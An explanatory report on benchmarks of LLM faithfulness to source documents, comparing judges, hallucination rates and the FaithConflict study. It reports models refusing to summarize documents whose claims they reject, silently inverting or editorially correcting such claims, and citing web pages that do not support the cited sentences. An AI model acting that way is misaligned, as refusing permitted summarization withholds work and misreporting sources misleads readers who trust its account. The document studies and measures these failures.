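| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Version 1 | 198 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Version 2 | 210 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | Version 2 | 183 | 46 |

The new judges catch many more faulty answers, but they also reject more good ones. On average, the three old judges passed 86 percent of the 320 answers and the two new ones passed 70 percent. The human raters passed 79 percent, so on answers like these, version 1's pass rate was about 7 points too high and version 2's is about 8 points too low.

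The change of judges could by itself explain why scores fell between the versions. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which apparently lists version 1 results, gives 87.8 percent for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 percent, 13.6 points lower than the preview, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15.4 points lower than before. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a top score of 83.6 percent in December 2024. A reader who compared that with the 74.2 percent from a year later might mistake stricter judging for a decline in the models' faithfulness.

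### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, updated its leaderboard in late 2025 because the top models' scores had become similar. It replaced 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex, such as a page from a technical manual on how a chip chooses its start-up mode.

Each model summarizes every article in at most a fifth of the article's length. The instructions forbid the model to infer anything or use its own knowledge. Vectara's detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

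Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 percent. These models reason at length before answering. They may therefore draw more inferences, which the instructions forbid even when the inferences are sound, but the published results include no test of that explanation. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles and generally higher for longer ones, so a model's rate on technical reports is probably higher than its overall rate.

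Vectara sells both the detector that produces these rates and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and it advertised both when it launched the leaderboard. So it has a commercial interest in showing that hallucinations are common. That doesn't mean the rates are wrong, but outsiders can't check the verdicts because Vectara keeps the articles private. Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge because of the limits of existing detectors.

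### Research reports with links

A research agent that searches the web has to find its sources as well as represent them correctly. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had agents built on 14 models write reports with links. A program split each report into sentences and matched them with their links. It then fetched each linked page and made three checks:

1. Does the link open?
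2. Is the page about the same topic as the sentence?
3. Does the page support the facts in the sentence?

A judge model answered the last two questions. It failed a sentence on the third question if the page contradicted the facts, left them out or made them uncertain. The table gives results for eight of the models.

| Model | Page on the same topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
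| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All of GPT-5.4's links opened, and almost all led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of those pages supported the sentence that cited them. Readers therefore learn little about whether a sentence is faithful by checking only that its link leads to a page on the right topic.

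These figures may rest on fewer reports than they seem to. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 research questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a report with valid citations is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3 or 96.7 percent. That is consistent with 30 questions per model but not with 130. If each model did get 30 questions, the 51.4 percent support score of the open model Pixtral Large comes from only five reports. Onweller and colleagues had people review 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts, which is enough to find obvious faults in the judge's instructions but not to measure its error rate on each model.

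More searching made the reports less faithful. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79 to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80 to 58 percent. The average drop was about 42 percentage points, which they mistakenly describe as 42 percent. In relative terms, GPT-5.4's score fell by more than three quarters.

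Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up which claims came from which source when they have too much material. Their rule for matching sentences to links could also contribute. The program applies a link at the end of a passage to every sentence before it that has no link of its own. An agent that has read more may write longer passages between links, and the program would then compare more sentences with pages that the agent cited only for later sentences. Repeating the comparison using only sentences that have their own link could separate the two explanations.

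Most of these support scores are lower than the 75 to 83 percent in Chen and colleagues' test, even though that test covered mostly older systems. The difference probably comes from the questions, how claims were matched with links, and the judge.

### Why the results differ

The three tests differ at almost every step between a model's text and its score.

| | FACTS Grounding, version 2 | Vectara | Onweller and colleagues |
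|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a request about a document | Summarize an article | Search the web and write a report |
| Length of answer | Long | At most a fifth of the article | A full report |
| What passes or fails | The whole answer | The whole summary | Each pair of a sentence and a link |
| Refusals | Count as failures | Left out of the rate | Reported as a separate success rate |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | Vectara's own detector | A language model with a fixed set of criteria |

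Differences in answer length alone could produce a large gap between scores on Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding. Suppose each claim a model writes has an independent 98 percent chance of being supported. A summary with 8 claims will then contain at least one unsupported claim 15 percent of the time, and an answer with 20 claims will 33 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rates were 13.6 percent on Vectara's leaderboard and 31 percent on FACTS Grounding. Its error rate per claim could have been the same on both, but nobody has published the number of claims per answer needed to check this.

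Refusals can also lower a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model would summarize 100 of 1,000 articles unfaithfully, but refuses to summarize 50 of those 100. Its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard would be 50 out of 950, or 5.3 percent, while its rate on a test that counts refusals as failures would be 10 percent. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its chart of the best models leaves out models that summarized less than 95 percent. This model summarized exactly 95 percent, so the cutoff would not exclude it.

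The choice of threshold can change the ranking if many summaries score close to it. Suppose each model writes 100 summaries. Model A has 4 that score below 0.4 and 8 that score between 0.4 and 0.5, while Model B has 7 and 1. With the threshold at 0.5, A's rate is 12 percent and B's is 8 percent. With the threshold at 0.4, A's rate is 4 percent and B's is 7 percent, so A ranks first instead of B. Vectara could show whether this happens by publishing its ranking at several thresholds.

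The leaderboards seem to disagree partly because they list different models. Gemini 3 Pro came fourth out of 15 on FACTS Grounding and missed the top 25 on Vectara's list, but Vectara's list includes many small models that Cheng and colleagues did not test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did well on both leaderboards. LLM Stats ranks it third out of 13 on FACTS Grounding, with 84.1 percent.

A reader can safely compare two models only within one version of one leaderboard. When choosing a model, it is better to rely on the test closest to the planned use. Vectara's rates are more informative for short summaries, and FACTS Grounding is more informative for detailed questions about a long document.

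### Sources that a model disagrees with

Standard faithfulness benchmarks mostly use sources that a model has no reason to reject. Zahraei and colleagues built FaithConflict to test models on sources they might reject. It has 940 pairs of invented documents. The documents in each pair are identical except for their central claim, which each presents as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one pair, the first document advises parents to put infants to sleep on their backs, as doctors recommend, and the second says that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs.

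Each model summarized every document in one sentence, and a judge model decided whether the summary was faithful. Zahraei and colleagues then calculated

gap = faithful share when the model accepts the claim − faithful share when it rejects the claim

A gap of zero means a model reports both kinds of claim equally well. All 22 model versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The table shows six of these versions.

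| Model | Faithful when it accepts the claim | Faithful when it rejects the claim | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, early version without safety training | 94.5% | 90.7% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |

The high scores in the second column show that the models could do the task. Within each model family, larger models tended to have larger gaps. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful, but the pattern is looser across families. For example, DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Llama 3.1 70B but has a smaller gap.

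The average gap varied greatly by subject. It was 30.7 points for dangerous health advice, false science and social prejudice, 16.8 points for ordinary facts and mathematics, and about zero for contested political, moral and scientific questions. Models therefore seem to alter a claim only when they have a strong prior that it is false. Few models can have a strong prior about employment rates in one job-training programme, so the effect on a typical evaluation report is probably small. It could be much larger for a report whose main finding contradicts a widely accepted view.

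### Eight ways to report a false claim

Zahraei and colleagues sorted the summaries into eight types. The invented examples below are for a document in which a large study confirms that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Type | Example | Counted as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.] | Yes |
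| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Added correction | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
| Reframing | This thought experiment imagines that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

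Some of these errors do much more harm than others, because a reader notices a refusal but has to open the document to discover a silent inversion. On the documents about health, science and prejudice, the later-stage Tulu 3 70B inverted 46.9 percent of the claims it rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inverted 1.3 percent of them and refused to summarize 46.6 percent. Across all subjects, refusals and added corrections make up roughly three quarters of Claude's unfaithful answers. Claude had the largest gap, but it departed from the source mostly in ways a reader can see, so the types of error matter as well as the gap when choosing a summarizer.

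The labels look reliable. Five people labelled 100 of the summaries, and their majority verdict on whether each was faithful matched the judge's every time. But their definitions are stricter than the careful-reader test. Under that test, an annotator would mark "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth" as supported and add the code "understated", because the study does make the claim.

### Where the gap comes from

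After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates example answers. In preference training, here done with direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In the final stage, it earns rewards for answers that pass a program's check. Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap after each stage for four models.

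| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training widened the gap the most and made the errors harder to notice. In Tulu 3 70B's summaries of the health, science and prejudice documents, silent inversions rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent, while hedging rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 percent. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the training pairs penalize a model much more for repeating a harmful claim than for misreporting a source.

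To test the role of safety training, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models with and without the safety examples. Leaving those examples out narrowed the gap after preference training by 7.5 points on the health, science and prejudice documents, but by only 1.6 points overall, from 21.8 to 20.2. Safety examples therefore explain some of the gap, but most of it has another cause. The gap fell further, from 21.6 to 10.7 points, when they changed the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of rejected claims counted as the better answers.

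Users who cannot retrain a model can still change their instructions. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 models to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgement. GPT-4o became 17.5 points more faithful to claims it rejected, but the instruction did not help five of the models. Gemma 3 12B became 26.3 points less faithful on documents about social prejudice, because it had often reported the claim and then added a separate disclaimer, and the instruction forbade disclaimers.

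The problem also affects judges. In another version of the test, the models read a document and chose whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The claim was always the document's own conclusion, so "supported" was always correct. Among 19 open model versions, the average gap on the health, science and prejudice documents was 33 points. A judge with this weakness would mark faithful summaries of a surprising report as unfaithful. Builders can check for it by including some false claims that the report supports.

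### How far the results apply

The invented documents average 264 words and state their false claims with great confidence. Real misinformation is often less formal. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real social-media posts containing false health claims, the models misreported 37 to 46 percent of them under the ordinary instructions. Silent inversions almost disappeared, and hedging became the most common error. Both kinds of text differ from a 200-page report with tables and appendices, where a summary has many findings to cover.

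The commercial models in the study also have successors now. Zahraei and colleagues did not record the exact versions they tested, so nobody can repeat the measurements exactly. Each model wrote only one summary per document under each set of instructions, but with 940 pairs, the larger gaps are far too big to be due to chance.

### Correcting a dangerous source openly

Zahraei and colleagues want a model that is asked what a document says to report the claim and put any disagreement in a separate note, though they accept that it should intervene when someone asks what to do. Some people would want the model to depart from a dangerous source even in a summary. A faithful summary of the document about infant sleep would pass on its advice with the authority of a large study, and a parent who read only the summary could put a child at risk.

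The separate note warns the parent and still lets a researcher who collects examples of bad advice see what the document says. A silent correction may protect the parent, but it leaves the researcher with a false record and hides from a doctor that a patient's leaflet contains dangerous advice. The note's weakness is that someone who copies the summary into another document may leave it out.

Other benchmarks may penalize the same note. Vectara instructs models to output only the summary and to use no knowledge of their own, so a model that adds a warning breaks two rules. On FACTS Grounding, a judge could fail the whole answer because the document does not support the warning. A builder who wants to allow open disagreement can tell models to put it under a fixed heading, such as "Note from the summarizer". The claim extractor can then exclude that part from the faithfulness score, and a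 person can check separately whether the warnings are correct.
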